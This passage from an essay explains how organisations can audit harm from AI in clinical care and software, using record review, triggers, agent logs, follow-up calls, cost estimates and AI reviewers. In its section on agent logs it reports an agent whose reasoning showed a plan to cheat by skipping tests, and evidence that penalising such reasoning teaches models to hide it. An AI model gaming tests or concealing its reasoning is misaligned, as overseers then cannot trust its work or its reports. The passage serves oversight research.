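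The limit allows for chance in sampling but assumes that reviewers recognise all the harm they see. If they recognise only half of it, the true rate could be twice the limit. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's first audit found no unsafe advice in 99 cases. By this rule, the true rate would be below about 3%, but later reviewers found a rate of 7.8%.

A software update also weakens the result. Suppose reviewers have read 3,000 decisions without finding harm, and the supplier then replaces the model. Those reviews describe the old version, and the organisation has to start a new count for the new one.

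### The same steps for software changes

In an invented example, a payments company makes 20,000 software changes in a year. Its engineers often use an AI agent to write code and run tests. One of the agent's changes removes a check against duplicate payments, and an engineer approves it. Over the next three weeks, 300 customers pay twice. Another engineer fixes the fault and records it as a billing bug, without mentioning AI.

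The company would list every change for which the agent proposed code, even if engineers rejected or rewrote it, and comparable changes that engineers wrote alone. For each change, it would save the agent's version, the request, the proposed code, the final code and the test results.

When an agent acts through other programs, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, also recommend keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. For example, an agent may fail to fix a bug because the code that connects it to its tools does not pass on all the error messages. Someone who saw only the finished code would blame the model. They also want investigators to see the agent's written reasoning, which in one case revealed a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But they cite evidence that penalising such reasoning can teach a model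 to hide it.

Triggers could include an outage within a day of a change, an urgent fix to the same lines, or a change that engineers reverse within two weeks. The urgent fix would flag the payment fault. Reviewers would first establish that 300 customers paid twice and that the change caused this, without knowing who or what had written the change. They would then open the log and find that the agent had removed the check. The company should report this both as one harmful change and as 300 affected customers, because either number alone would be misleading.

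Reviewers can test the cause more directly in software than in medicine. They can run the old and new versions on the same payments and see whether the fault disappears, but they can't treat the woman again with the right dose.

The unflagged changes are harder to check, because a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether a customer lost money. Reviewers would also have to search complaints and refunds. If they checked 300 of 19,000 unflagged changes and found no harm, as many as 190 harmful ones could remain.

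### Harm that never reaches the log

The log does not record all AI use or all harm. A doctor may ask a chatbot on a personal phone, and a patient who gets worse may go to another clinic. Healthcare Innovation quotes Nicoleta Economou as saying that many health systems have no consistent way to link a safety event to a particular AI system.

Following up a random sample of people can find some of the harm that records miss. Fewer than four in ten patients answered Penda's routine calls, but the trial's staff called on days 3 and 14 and kept trying those they couldn't reach. Only 90 of about 9,700 patients were lost to follow-up. A hospital could do the same for a few hundred patients a year, though two weeks of follow-up would be too short to reveal a missed cancer.

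Some patients are harmed even when the decisions about their own care were sound. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that correct AI recommendations can overwhelm specialists with referrals. If a tool finds 50 extra patients who need a specialist, a patient it never assessed may wait three months longer. A reviewer who reads that patient's record will find no AI output. The hospital would have to track waiting times, because no sample of individual AI-assisted decisions would reveal the cause.

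Omissions are also difficult because they remove the evidence that a record review depends on. If a patient mentions chest pain and an AI scribe leaves it out, a later reader sees a complete-looking note about a sore knee. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians found accidental omissions in 64 of 356 notes drafted by an AI scribe. Nineteen notes contained an error of some kind that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

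*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes regular audits of AI outputs against the source records. For an AI scribe, the source is the conversation, so the clinic would have to keep recordings of a random sample of visits. Reviewers also need a list of errors to look for. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol, has physicians check AI-written discharge documents for seven kinds of error, including missing instructions, warnings and follow-up appointments.

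### Privacy and cost

Recordings and complete logs put patients' privacy at risk. In Agweyu's record review, data managers used automated scripts to remove names and other identifiers, and the reviewers signed confidentiality agreements and read the records on a secure site. A review that follows patients over time can't discard their identities completely, because someone has to connect an order with a later admission. One person outside the review team could hold the key that links records to patients, and give the reviewers only the linked records. The organisation could also keep the basic fields for every decision but recordings only for the sampled ones.

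Staff have reason to worry too. As part of its coaching, Penda showed each officer how often they left serious alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues, but an employer could use such data to punish people. Staff might then follow bad advice to keep overrides off their records, which would make care more dangerous and the log less useful.

The cost of review is substantial but not prohibitive. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each received $1,000 to review 80 visits, or $12.50 a visit. At that rate, having two reviewers check each of the 1,400 decisions in the hospital example would cost $35,000, or 35 cents per decision when spread over all 100,000 decisions. This leaves out software, training and the panel, and some reviewers would want higher pay. The AI cost about 4 cents per patient in the Kenyan trial,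 so checking its work could easily cost more than running it.

A small clinic can't review 1,000 unflagged decisions on its own, but clinics that use the same version of the same system could pool their samples. Pooling makes more sense here than for ordinary medical errors, because a software fault can recur in every clinic. The clinics would need one team of reviewers to make their results comparable. PSNet describes a Swedish study in which five experienced teams read the same hospital records and agreed on adverse events only slightly more often than by chance.

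### Hindsight and AI reviewers

A separate group of reviewers could judge each decision without knowing how it ended. In the hospital example, they would receive the inputs and outputs for the 65 harmful decisions, mixed with those for 65 similar decisions that ended well. If they criticise the outputs equally often in both sets, the outputs that preceded harm were probably no worse than usual. This adds only 130 cases to review. Blind review would not remove hindsight from the first judgment, on whether the decision contributed to the harm, because reviewers need to know the outcome to make that judgment.

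Organisations will be tempted to save money by using AI as the reviewer. Korom and colleagues used both physicians and GPT-4.1 as reviewers. The physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with the AI tool than in the group without it. GPT-4.1 found 22% and 19% fewer, respectively. It may have found larger reductions because it judged more consistently, since reviewers' random mistakes tend to hide real differences. But the tool ran on GPT-4o, from the same company, and GPT-4.1 may have rated notes more favourably when a related model had helped to shape them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

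The greater danger is that the reviewing model makes the same mistake as the system it reviews. Suppose a system gives harmful advice in 100 cases, and in 40 of them the cause is a mistake about a drug that the reviewing model also makes. If the reviewer catches 90% of the other 60 cases and none of these 40, it finds 54 of the 100. A test on errors made by human doctors might still show a sensitivity of 90%, because doctors would not all make that mistake.

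A model from another company might help, but companies train their models on much of the same text. It is therefore safer to use AI for screening than for the final judgement. AI could read all 100,000 decisions and add its flags to the other triggers, while people judged the flagged cases and read a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they found several patients in the unflagged sample with the same drug injury, the organisation would have good reason to suspect that the models shared a blind spot.
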